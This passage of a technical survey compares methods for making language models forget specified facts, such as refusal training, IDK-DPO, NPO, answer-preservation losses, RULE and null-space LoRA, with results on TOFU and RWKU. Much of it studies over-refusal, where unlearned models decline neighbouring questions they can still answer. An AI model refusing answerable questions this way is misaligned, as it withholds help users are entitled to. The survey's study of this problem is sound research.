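| IDK-DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retain model, for comparison | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | |

IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO have almost the same overall score for opposite reasons. IDK fine-tuning removed very little, while IDK-DPO removed more than the retain model lacks, with a forgetting score of 0.56 against 0.31. IDK-DPO's forgetting score is close to that of NPO, which has only a rejected answer, so most of the forgetting probably comes from training against the forgotten answer. This suggests that a tuned IDK-DPO model, unlike the one in the example, does not just learn the ignorance statement and leave the answer untouched.

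The utility of 0.95 is also much better than the replies from 2024 would suggest. A model that refused many questions outside the forget set would have scored far lower. Careful tuning seems to make a large difference to IDK-DPO.

Dorna and colleagues are unsure about the ranking. They point out that different ways of combining the scores give very different orders, as the last column shows. Without the privacy score, IDK-DPO moves from seventh place to third, IDK fine-tuning drops to last, and GradDiff goes from last to first because it forgets so aggressively. By the same formula, the retain model, which represents perfect unlearning, would score about 0.47, putting it near the bottom, below IDK-DPO and five other methods. The ranking without the privacy score is therefore a poor guide if the aim is to imitate the retain model, though it may suit someone who only wants the knowledge gone.

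Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the forgetting and utility scores, because a developer wouldn't have the retain model needed to compute the privacy score. They warn that this way of choosing settings can strongly affect the ranking. It favours settings that forget as much as possible without harming utility, but the final ranking then penalises those settings for going beyond the retain model. Other settings of IDK-DPO or NPO might have ended closer to the retain model and scored better on privacy.

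The individual measures are not fully reliable either. In Dorna and colleagues' tests, the membership inference attacks were good at telling models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't, but later changes to the model, such as storing its weights at lower precision, easily upset their results. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated those tests on 150 unlearned models from the same eight methods. Dorna and colleagues had marked a measure down only when it showed knowledge coming back. Lee and colleagues also marked it down when it showed knowledge dropping, since a drop may only mean that the model writes worse.

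Two of the four parts of the forgetting score are the truth ratio and extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. The truth ratio got 0.95 for detecting knowledge but only 0.38 for stability, while extraction strength got 0.86 for stability. The forgetting scores of the two IDK methods, 0.56 and 0.08, differ enough that the gap is probably real, but the gap between IDK-DPO and NPO is too small to mean much.

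### Later comparisons

In 2026, Lu and colleagues ran IDK-DPO and NPO on two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, again with 10 percent of TOFU to forget. They kept the original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The table gives the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones, and the truth ratio, which rises as the true answer becomes less probable relative to false ones.

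| Model | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Truth ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before unlearning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama retain model | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Llama with IDK-DPO | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Llama with NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Qwen before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen retain model | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen with IDK-DPO | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
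| Qwen with NPO | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Here IDK-DPO preserved more on the retain set than NPO, and much more on Llama. One would expect the opposite from the 2024 results. But NPO kept 99 percent of the original utility after Dorna and colleagues tuned it, so the settings here probably explain much of its collapse on Llama.

IDK-DPO almost completely changed the model's replies on the forget set. Its overlap was far below the retain model's because it refused to answer. But its preference for true answers over false ones, measured by the truth ratio, changed little. IDK-DPO moved the truth ratio only 14 percent of the way from the original model to the retain model for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen, compared with 55 and 59 percent for NPO.

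The truth ratio would stay the same if training had mostly made the ignorance statement more likely and left the old answer as likely as before. But it would also stay the same if true and false answers became less likely together, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

The size of the forget set matters too. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports scores after forgetting only 1 percent of TOFU, or two authors. With a retain loss, IDK-DPO had a word overlap of 93 out of 100 on real authors and 88 on world facts. NPO scored 92 and 89, and IDK fine-tuning scored 87 and 86. These scores give no sign that IDK-DPO made the model claim not to know ordinary facts, although forty forget-set questions give it much less training in refusal than four hundred.

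Nearly all of this evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They found that teaching a model about TOFU's fictitious authors already made it substantially worse at following instructions, so later losses of general ability are hard to interpret. They prefer WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that models learn in ordinary training.

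The usual WMDP test is multiple choice, and Fan and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully capture the effects of refusal-based methods. A model that would answer "I don't know" to an open-ended question has to pick one of the listed options, so its score may be a poor measure of how it replies to a user. They therefore add open-ended questions.

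## How refusal spreads to questions the model should still answer

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors, then asked it to name a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica. The answer is Jordan Sinclair, who was not among the 20. The model replied "I'm not sure" after IDK-DPO and "That's a mystery to me as well" after IDK fine-tuning. Both methods included a retain loss, which is supposed to prevent such refusals.

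Over-refusal means refusing questions outside the forget set that the model could answer before unlearning. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) describes it as refusal that extends to neighbouring domains. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, it spread much further. After IDK fine-tuning on questions about ten authors, the model's replies to TOFU's questions about world facts, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower, shared no words with the correct answers.

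### Similar questions, same refusal

Suppose the retain set contains another invented author, Ada Brenn, whose mother was a baker. The question about her mother's job differs from the one about Tomas Ferrow's mother only in the name. Training that makes "I'm drawing a blank on that one" more likely after the question about Ferrow's mother will probably make it more likely after the one about Brenn's too.

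Gradient ascent and NPO have a similar side effect. When they lower the probability of answers the model should forget, they also lower the probability of answers it should keep. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual retain losses deal with this side effect because they keep up the probability of the correct answer. However, neither of these retain losses directly lowers the probability of a refusal.

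As evidence, they tracked IDK fine-tuning with a retain loss as it trained a model to forget ten authors. Word overlap with the correct answers fell at almost the same rate on the forget set and the retain set, so the model was refusing most questions in both. The probabilities of the original answers changed much less. The table gives their final scores for both methods with an ordinary retain loss. The probability column gives the average token probability for correct answers about retained authors.

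| Method and authors forgotten | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors | Probability, retained authors | Overlap, real authors | Overlap, world facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDK fine-tuning, 2 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| IDK fine-tuning, 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| IDK fine-tuning, 20 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IDK-DPO, 2 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
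| IDK-DPO, 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| IDK-DPO, 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

When the model had to forget two authors, IDK fine-tuning damaged its replies about retained authors but hardly affected more distant questions. When it had to forget ten, refusal spread to the distant questions as well. A larger forget set also means more training steps, so these runs don't separate the effect of more authors from that of more training.

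The probabilities fell somewhat, especially after IDK-DPO, which trains against the old answers. But they don't explain the replies. After NPO with a retain loss on the same ten authors, the correct answers about retained authors had an average probability of only 0.32, yet the overlap was 0.53. The IDK fine-tuned model assigned the correct answers more than twice that probability but almost never produced them.

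The average probability of the correct answer's tokens can stay high even when the model refuses, because Yuan and colleagues score each token as if the model had already written the correct tokens before it. Suppose every token in a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.9, and unlearning cuts the first token's probability to 0.009. The average drops only from 0.90 to 0.88, but a user will hardly ever see the answer because the model now starts with "I'm".

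The same arithmetic suggests that their explanation needs a small correction. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, so a retain loss that kept the first token of the correct answer at 0.9 would leave at most 0.1 for refusals. The ordinary loss includes that token only as one of fifty. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* defines the loss as an average over the answer's tokens, so in this example it would rise only from 0.11 to 0.20, even though the model has stopped answering the question.

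Another common retain loss penalises changes in the model's whole next-token distribution, including an increase in the probability of "I'm". But this loss is also computed over the tokens of the correct answer, and only the first position has much to do with refusing. IDK-DPO collapsed just as badly with this loss.

Chen and colleagues, who also expected abstention to spread, avoid this weakness by having the model write its own reply to a retained question. They then compare the model's next-token distributions along that reply with those of a frozen copy that has the correct answer in its prompt. If the model writes an eight-token refusal, the first token counts for an eighth of the loss on that reply instead of a fiftieth.

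If refusal spreads because questions are similar, it should most affect the questions worded most like those the model was trained to forget. Chang and Lee (2025) found this pattern in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* when they made models forget individual entities. Performance fell more on questions with the same sentence structure than on questions about the same field or related entities. For example, "When was J. K. Rowling born?" has the same structure as a question about anyone else's birthday.

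Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, saw something similar after making a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster. Their test set includes a question about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, which resembles a forget-set question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. One of their methods, JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea", reduced accuracy on such lookalike questions from 36 to 24 percent, while accuracy on general knowledge rose from 86 to 88 percent. NPO, which doesn't train a refusal, reduced accuracy on the lookalikes to 26 percent, so similar wording can also lower accuracy without refusal training.

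### A retain loss that includes the refusal

Yuan and colleagues propose an answer-preservation loss, which compares the correct answer to a retained question with a refusal of the same question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the retain set, $y$ is its correct answer, and $y_{\text{idk}}$ is a refusal drawn at random from TOFU's list of 100. The loss resembles IDK-DPO, but with the answer preferred and the refusal rejected. Unlike IDK-DPO, it has no reference model, so it depends on the current probabilities of the two replies and not on how much those probabilities have changed.

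To see what it does in training, let $g = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)$ be the gap between the two log-probabilities. The loss for one example is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{-\beta g})$. Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $-1/(1+e^{\beta g})$, which gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = W\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta g}}$$

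Training moves against the gradient, so it makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely. The weight $W$ scales both changes.

Suppose the model starts with a log-probability of −5 for the answer about Ada Brenn's mother and −40 for the refusal. The gap is 35, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the weight is about 0.03. If unlearning then raises the refusal to −10, the gap shrinks to 5 and the weight grows to 0.38. The weight is 0.5 when the two replies are equally likely, and it approaches 1 as the refusal becomes much more likely than the answer. The loss therefore has very little effect until the refusal's log-probability gets close to the answer's. With a reference model, as in DPO, every example would have started with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely the refusal was.

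In this example, the loss reaches half strength when the two replies are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.7 percent. If all 100 refusals on the list had that probability, the model would refuse about two times in three, so this point is not as early as it may seem.

On TOFU, replacing the ordinary retain loss with the answer preservation loss nearly stopped the collapse. Yuan and colleagues compute model utility from six measures, including word overlap, probability and whether a reply agrees with the correct answer. After IDK fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, utility was 0.67 when the model was trained to forget two authors, 0.00 for ten and 0.06 for twenty. With answer preservation, it was 0.76, 0.75 and 0.75.

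Answers about the retained authors also got worse in ways these figures don't show. Yuan and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether each reply contained only information that follows from the correct answer. With answer preservation, 92 percent of replies about retained authors passed when the model had forgotten two authors, but only 65 percent passed after ten and 63 percent after twenty.

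The new loss also raised IDK-DPO's utility from zero to 0.72 after ten authors and 0.70 after twenty. This suggests that weak protection of the retain set was a large part of the problem, whichever loss trained the refusals. But IDK-DPO's forget efficacy, which is one minus the average of several scores on the forget set, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 for ten authors and from 0.80 to 0.54 for twenty. IDK fine-tuning's forget efficacy fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.75 and from 0.76 to 0.74.

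High forget efficacy doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence in the forgotten answers stayed close to its original level after both IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO.

### Forgetting real people

The TOFU models had just learned their facts from a small dataset. To test unlearning on knowledge from ordinary training, Yuan and colleagues chose 20 real people Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about, including the Italian film director Dario Argento. They used 20 questions about each person, with the model's own answers as the material to forget.

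Another 40 people served as neighbours. Questions about 20 of them went into the retain loss, and questions about the other 20, who played no part in the unlearning, tested what the model still knew. For the older methods, Yuan and colleagues tried two training lengths and three learning rates and reported the best results.

They also ran the general benchmarks TriviaQA (short factual questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

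| Model | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.6145 | 0.3040 | 0.5108 | 0.6384 | 0.7551 |
| IDK-DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.0000 | 0.8574 | 0.0856 | 0.6216 | 0.7248 |
| IDK fine-tuning, ordinary retain loss | 0.0000 | 0.8210 | 0.2477 | 0.6248 | 0.7453 |
| IDK fine-tuning, answer preservation | 0.5311 | 0.8244 | 0.3360 | 0.6204 | 0.7324 |
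| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.2144 | 0.6756 | 0.0000 | 0.5349 | 0.6929 |

A utility of 0.0000 looks as if the model had lost everything it knew about the neighbours. But utility is a harmonic mean, so a single score of zero brings the whole figure to zero. These are the six scores behind it:

| Score on the test neighbours | Before unlearning | IDK-DPO | IDK fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
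| Word overlap | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Truth ratio, converted so that higher is better | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Variety of tokens in the reply | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original reply | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Share of replies that imply the correct answer | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The arithmetic means are 0.70 before unlearning, 0.28 after IDK-DPO and 0.31 after IDK fine-tuning. Both unlearned models received the maximum score for variety, because a short refusal doesn't repeat any tokens. So the zero exaggerates the loss of knowledge, but it describes the replies accurately, since none of the replies to the 400 test questions implied the correct answer.

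IDK fine-tuning left the correct answers about the neighbours slightly more likely than before, so these models refused questions whose answers they still had. IDK-DPO lowered the probability of the correct answers almost as much for the neighbours (about 35 percent) as for the people it was meant to forget (about 40 percent).

The TriviaQA results are weaker evidence that refusals spread, because the score fell to zero under NPO, which doesn't train the model to refuse. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA suffers because its short questions and answers resemble those in the forget set, which could hurt any method. MMLU can't show much over-refusal either, because it is multiple choice. GSM8K is more informative because it requires a written solution. Its scores fell only slightly after either kind of refusal training, so the refusals did not extend to arithmetic.

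Answer preservation restored most of the neighbour utility, but the model still lost about a third of its TriviaQA score. The answer preservation loss function compares answers with refusals only on questions about people in the retain set, so it doesn't directly protect trivia about anything else.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA adapters instead of changing all the weights. IDK fine-tuning now kept most of its TriviaQA score (0.46), but IDK-DPO did not (0.12), and neighbour utility remained zero for both. On TOFU, however, LoRA prevented IDK-DPO's collapse, with a utility of 0.70 after unlearning ten authors and 0.73 after twenty. Part of this gain came from forgetting less, as forget efficacy fell to 0.55 and 0.40. Lu and colleagues also used LoRA in their comparison, where IDK-DPO preserved performance on the retain set rather well.

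### Repeated requests

Requests to be forgotten are unlikely to arrive all at once. Yuan and colleagues therefore divided TOFU into batches and unlearned them in sequence, starting each round from the model the previous round produced. The retain set was the data not yet selected for unlearning, so it shrank with every round.

Ten rounds of unlearning, each covering 1 percent of the data, removed a tenth of the authors. IDK-DPO, NPO and gradient ascent all fell to almost zero utility at some point during these rounds. IDK fine-tuning avoided this even with the ordinary retain loss, and answer preservation kept utility higher.

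With larger batches of 5 or 10 percent, utility under answer preservation declined in the last few rounds and was close to zero once the model had forgotten 90 percent of the authors. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports that IDK fine-tuning with an ordinary retain loss deteriorated similarly, starting moderately well and getting much worse over successive rounds.

In the late failure, unlike the earlier ones, replies about the remaining invented authors stayed stable, and most of the decline came from questions about real authors and world facts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the adaptive weight is the cause. When only a few hundred retained questions are left, the model can easily make their answers far more likely than any refusal. A gap of 35 leaves a weight of only 0.03, so the loss has little influence on the model and leaves its general knowledge exposed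 to the training on refusals.

To compensate, they brought the retain set up to 2,000 examples with random samples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions unrelated to TOFU, which implies that 1,600 of the examples in the final round came from Alpaca. Adding these samples substantially reduced the decline, but this doesn't confirm their explanation, because training on general instructions might protect general knowledge regardless of what happened to the weight.

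Retain data unrelated to the forget set is probably not enough on its own. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), models had to forget science questions while keeping their ability to answer others. All the existing methods in the comparison did much worse when 90 percent of the retain data came from outside the science dataset. Material that resembles the forget set is most at risk, and a developer may have very little of it. Yuan and colleagues leave open how to expand a retain set that is much smaller than the forget set.

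### Later tests

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) contains the closest replication. On TOFU, IDK-DPO again had zero utility after unlearning ten or twenty authors, and IDK fine-tuning scored zero after ten and 5 out of 100 after twenty. With answer preservation, the scores were 75 and 74. On real people, utility again fell to zero for both methods with the ordinary retain loss, compared with 53 with answer preservation and 61 before unlearning.

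This suggests the collapse is reproducible under similar settings, but it gives little evidence about other settings. The general benchmark scores for these methods match those of Yuan and colleagues to the last digit, so they aren't additional evidence.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, got a much better result from IDK-DPO. They used LoRA to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 98 questions about 20 little-known people from Wikipedia. Their retain set had 1,801 questions about related places, people in similar professions and general knowledge. They repeated the forget-set questions so that each retain question had a partner, and paired questions about the same person where possible. Forget efficacy rose from 0.30 to around 0.85, while utility on a separate test set stayed close to its original 0.73.

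They attribute much of this to abandoning the usual practice of using one retain example for each forget example, which Yuan and colleagues also followed. But their comparison also changes the amount of training, since over four passes the usual method trained on 392 pairs of questions and theirs on 7,204. When they ran the usual method for 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, it reached a forget efficacy of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78. So the one-to-one ratio can't be what ruins a model, at least if each pass draws new retain questions from a large and varied pool. LoRA and the small forget set may have helped too.

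The choice of retain questions matters as well as their number. Chang and Lee found that a retain set of questions worded like the forget questions protected other questions of that form. On the remaining questions, it did about as well as other retain sets, or better. Peleg and colleagues built a training set that includes lookalike questions and unrelated uses of words such as "Challenger". It raised JensUn's average accuracy outside the forget set from 46 to 49 percent, compared with 51 percent before unlearning, but did not improve NPO's accuracy.

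Bushipaka and colleagues also mention a problem, found by Thaker and colleagues, that a larger retain set may not fix. When a prompt contained both a forget-set question and a retain-set question, the unlearned models tended either to say "I don't know" to both or to answer both correctly. Tests that ask one question at a time would miss this.

A model may also do well on retained questions only because it was trained on them during unlearning. The benchmark in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which covers five historical events, therefore includes 100 questions about related events that were not used in the retain loss. For the Challenger disaster, for example, the model is trained on questions about Apollo 11 and tested on questions about Apollo 17.

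In most of these experiments, the evidence for over-refusal is a drop in scores, which wrong answers could also cause. *Unlearning That Lasts*, for example, uses a language model to check only whether a reply matches the correct answer, so a refusal and a wrong answer get the same mark.

A count of complete refusals could miss partial ones. Peleg and colleagues asked a model unlearned with JensUn which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". Before unlearning, the model correctly answered "L". Afterwards it replied that there was "No double 'l'" in the word. On a forget-set question about Britney Spears, a JensUn model answered "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", which Peleg and colleagues interpret as the start of "No idea" followed by something else. The reply about the letters may have the same origin. If so, part of the refusal had spread to a spelling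 question, where a grader would mark it as a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

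## Methods that confine refusal to the forgotten material

A test of whether a model refuses only on forgotten material needs questions just outside it. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with such questions, built around 200 famous people. A model that has forgotten Stephen King, for example, should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. RWKU has 13,131 test prompts about the people to forget and 11,379 about their neighbours, which are related subjects linked from their Wikipedia pages. The prompts are questions or sentences with a gap to fill. There are also nine kinds of adversarial prompt about the forgotten people, such as questions in another language.

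Unlike TOFU, RWKU supplies only the person's name, without a forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues argue that a developer could hardly find every text that taught a model about someone, and that reusing private text for unlearning could leak it. Users of the benchmark therefore have to generate training material.

Their own test of IDK fine-tuning without a retain loss shows why the neighbours matter. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about one person at a time. The table gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

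| Test prompts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten person, questions | 76 | 13 |
| Forgotten person, gaps to fill | 86 | 73 |
| Neighbours, questions | 85 | 46 |
| Neighbours, gaps to fill | 96 | 87 |

The model lost almost half its score on questions about neighbours, but its score on TriviaQA rose from 54 to 59. The TriviaQA prompts began with six worked examples, which may have made the model more likely to answer. It could still complete most sentences about the person it was meant to forget. The training examples were all questions, and whether the model refused apparently depended on the form of the prompt as much as its subject.

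### RULE: rewards on both sides of the line

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse only questions about the forgotten material. The model writes its own replies, a formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

The method starts with a short round of supervised refusal training on questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about one person, such as Stephen King. The refusals name him, as in "I'm not certain about Stephen King". Reinforcement learning then uses more prompts about King, mixed with boundary questions that GPT-4o-mini writes by replacing King with another well-known figure, such as J. K. Rowling, and keeping the wording as close as possible. Chang and Lee found this kind of lookalike question most at risk.

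A reply to a question about King earns a reward of 0.5 for matching a phrase on a list of refusals and another 0.5 for mentioning King. A reply to a boundary question earns 0.5 for matching none of those phrases and another 0.5 for sharing enough words with the original model's answer.

| Question about | Reply | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King's first novel | "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." | 1 |
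| King's first novel | "I don't know." | 0.5 |
| King's first novel | "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0.5 |
| Rowling's first novel | An answer close to the original model's | 1 |
| Rowling's first novel | An answer unlike the original model's | 0.5 |
| Rowling's first novel | "I'm not familiar with J. K. Rowling." | 0 |

The answer-preservation loss also favours answers over refusals on retained questions, but it compares an answer and a refusal that the experimenter supplies, whereas RULE penalises refusals that the model produces.

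The reward is crude in places. It doesn't check whether a reply contains the forgotten fact, so a model could say it doesn't know about Stephen King, then name *Carrie*, and still receive the full reward. The list of phrases includes "didn't have", so "She didn't have children" would count as a refusal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the list agreed with human judgement in over 95 percent of sampled cases.

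They tried three learning algorithms, including GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to the same prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Four replies with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would get weights of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four have the same reward, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The supervised round comes first because a model that confidently answers every question about King, and names him each time, gets 0.5 for every reply, so GRPO can't teach it that refusing would earn more.

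The table shows results on RWKU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Naturalness is an automated rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies about the forgotten person are.

| Version | Overlap, forgotten person | Overlap, neighbours | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| Supervised refusal round only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
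| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE with Reinforce++, another algorithm | 22.6 | 64.2 | 81.6 |
| GRPO without the supervised round | 71.4 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| GRPO with an instruction to refuse in place of that round | 44.2 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| GRPO with the boundary questions replaced | 19.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved forgetting compared with the supervised round alone, but results on the neighbours were slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from fill-in-the-blank sentences about the forgotten person, where overlap fell from 77 to 28.

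The supervised round is a weak comparison because it was only meant as a warm-up. The fuller refusal training that Jin and colleagues tested on the same type of model lowered overlap for the forgotten person to 33, close to RULE's 28. But it lowered scores on questions about neighbours by 40 points, while RULE with GRPO lowered them by only 11. The two experiments started from slightly different scores and may have used different people, but the difference is large. On gap sentences about neighbours, refusal training did less damage than RULE, lowering scores by 9 points rather than 17. RULE seems to have tied the refusals more closely to the person and less to the form of the prompt.

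The boundary questions matter most for the neighbours. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced them with questions about an unrelated person from the benchmark, overlap on neighbours fell sharply to 24. They describe this as a collapse into universal refusal. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because fluent refusals should have been rated highly for readability, and this model had very low naturalness.

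According to the paper's abstract, its method improves on earlier ones by up to 17.5 points in forgetting and 16.3 in naturalness. The first gain comes from the version trained with Reinforce++ and the second from the version trained with GRPO. Both versions scored lower on the neighbours, by 23 points with Reinforce++ and 14 with GRPO. General benchmarks again showed no harm, and with GRPO the scores for reasoning and TriviaQA each rose by about a point.

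The evidence from other models is more limited. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RULE scored 33.9 for the forgotten person and 68.9 for neighbours. The scores for the unmodified model, the older methods and the supervised round are identical to those for Llama-3, so they were probably copied and are not evidence of how those methods perform on the newer model. In another test, RULE was used to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, and the model's score for retained knowledge was 55.6, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares some of RULE's authors, reports a score of only 46.3 for RULE on that test.

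Pang and colleagues noticed that many prompts soon earn high rewards for every reply, so the model learns almost nothing from them under GRPO. The prompts that still go wrong tend to lie near the line between forgotten and retained material. The researchers store the replies to these hard prompts and train on them again later. This raised the retained score on the Harry Potter test from 46.3 to 56.2. Training took 5 to 11 percent longer across three benchmarks. When they stored random prompts instead, performance fell back to about RULE's level. On RWKU, the overlap for neighbours rose only from 73.7 to 74.1.

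*ASRU* (2026) applies the same idea to models that also take images. Steering such a model towards refusal made it refuse unnecessarily on the retain set, so the paper then applies reinforcement learning, using retained examples that closely resemble the forgotten ones. The reward need not favour refusals. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) includes a reward for refusing only as a contrast. One of its main rewards scores refusals at zero and favours useful answers about the broader topic that leave out the forgotten facts.

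### Restricting the directions in which the weights can change

A different approach limits how training can change the weights. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, try to make changes that barely affect the model's answers to retained questions.

A language model turns each prompt into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, which its layers multiply by matrices of weights. When a vector $h$ enters a matrix $W$, the output is $Wh$. Unlearning adds a change $\Delta W$ to the matrix, which shifts the output by $\Delta W h$. If that shift is zero for a retained question, the matrix gives the same output as before. The method therefore confines the change to directions at right angles to the vectors of retained questions. The paper calls the set of these directions the null space.

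Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and every retained question arrives as a multiple of $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. One of them is $(4, 3)$, and the question about Tomas Ferrow's mother is $(1, 0)$. The method removes the part of each vector that lies along $u$ before the change can act on it:

$$P^{\perp}h = h - u\,(u \cdot h)$$

For the retained question, $u \cdot h$ is 5, and $(4, 3) - 5\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0, 0)$, so the change multiplies zero, whatever training does to it. For Ferrow's question, $u \cdot h$ is 0.8, which leaves $(0.36, -0.48)$, so training can still turn the answer into a refusal.

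Real retained questions don't all lie on one line. If another one has the vector $(4, 3.5)$, the subtraction leaves $(-0.24, 0.32)$. This is small compared with the original vector but two thirds as long as what remains of Ferrow's question, so a change large enough to produce a refusal for Ferrow's question could disturb this one too. The subtraction also leaves little of the question to forget if that question lies almost along $u$, as it might if the retain set were full of questions about other people's mothers.

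Ju and colleagues run the retained questions through the model and find the main directions of the resulting vectors. They use at most 128 directions for each matrix, in a space with thousands of dimensions. On TOFU, they take the vector at the last token of the prompt, which seems a good choice for preventing over-refusal because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that position. They then train LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of the last 16 layers, with the subtraction built in.

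For the "response-specified" part of the method, another language model writes a separate refusal in advance for each forget-set question. The refusal for the question about the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father explains that family information should not be disclosed, then politely declines and offers to discuss literary themes instead, without claiming ignorance. The loss rewards this refusal, applies gradient ascent to the old answer, and includes an ordinary retain loss. Some other methods erase the answer before teaching the refusal, but this one does both at once.

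The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after forgetting 5 percent of TOFU, or ten authors. High extraction strength means the old answer is easy to recover.

| Version | Overlap, retained authors | Model utility | Extraction strength, forgotten authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.957 |
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary LoRA, no null space | 0.902 | 0.612 | 0.000 |
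| No retain loss | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No gradient ascent on the old answer | 0.980 | 0.627 | 0.830 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 0.096 | 0.036 |

An overlap of 0.963 implies few refusals about retained authors, and the overlap was 0.964 after forgetting twenty authors. Yuan and colleagues had found an overlap of 0.01 after ordinary IDK fine-tuning on ten. The null space explains only a small part of that difference, since ordinary LoRA with the same loss already reached 0.902. With the null space but no retain loss, the overlap was only 0.297. The restriction therefore improves results when added to a retain loss but can't replace it, perhaps because gradient ascent keeps enlarging the change until even small remainders matter.

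The version without gradient ascent kept its retained answers perfectly and learned the refusals well, but the old answers were still easy to extract. It is close to IDK fine-tuning, so refusal training doesn't have to make the model refuse the retained questions too, at least with LoRA, a strong retain loss and a tailored refusal for each question.

The full method's forget quality was about $10^{-6}$, far below the 0.05 needed for success, as expected of a model trained to decline. NPO passed at 0.088 but kept only 15 percent of the original utility. Ju and colleagues ran NPO with default settings, so the comparison probably understates its performance.

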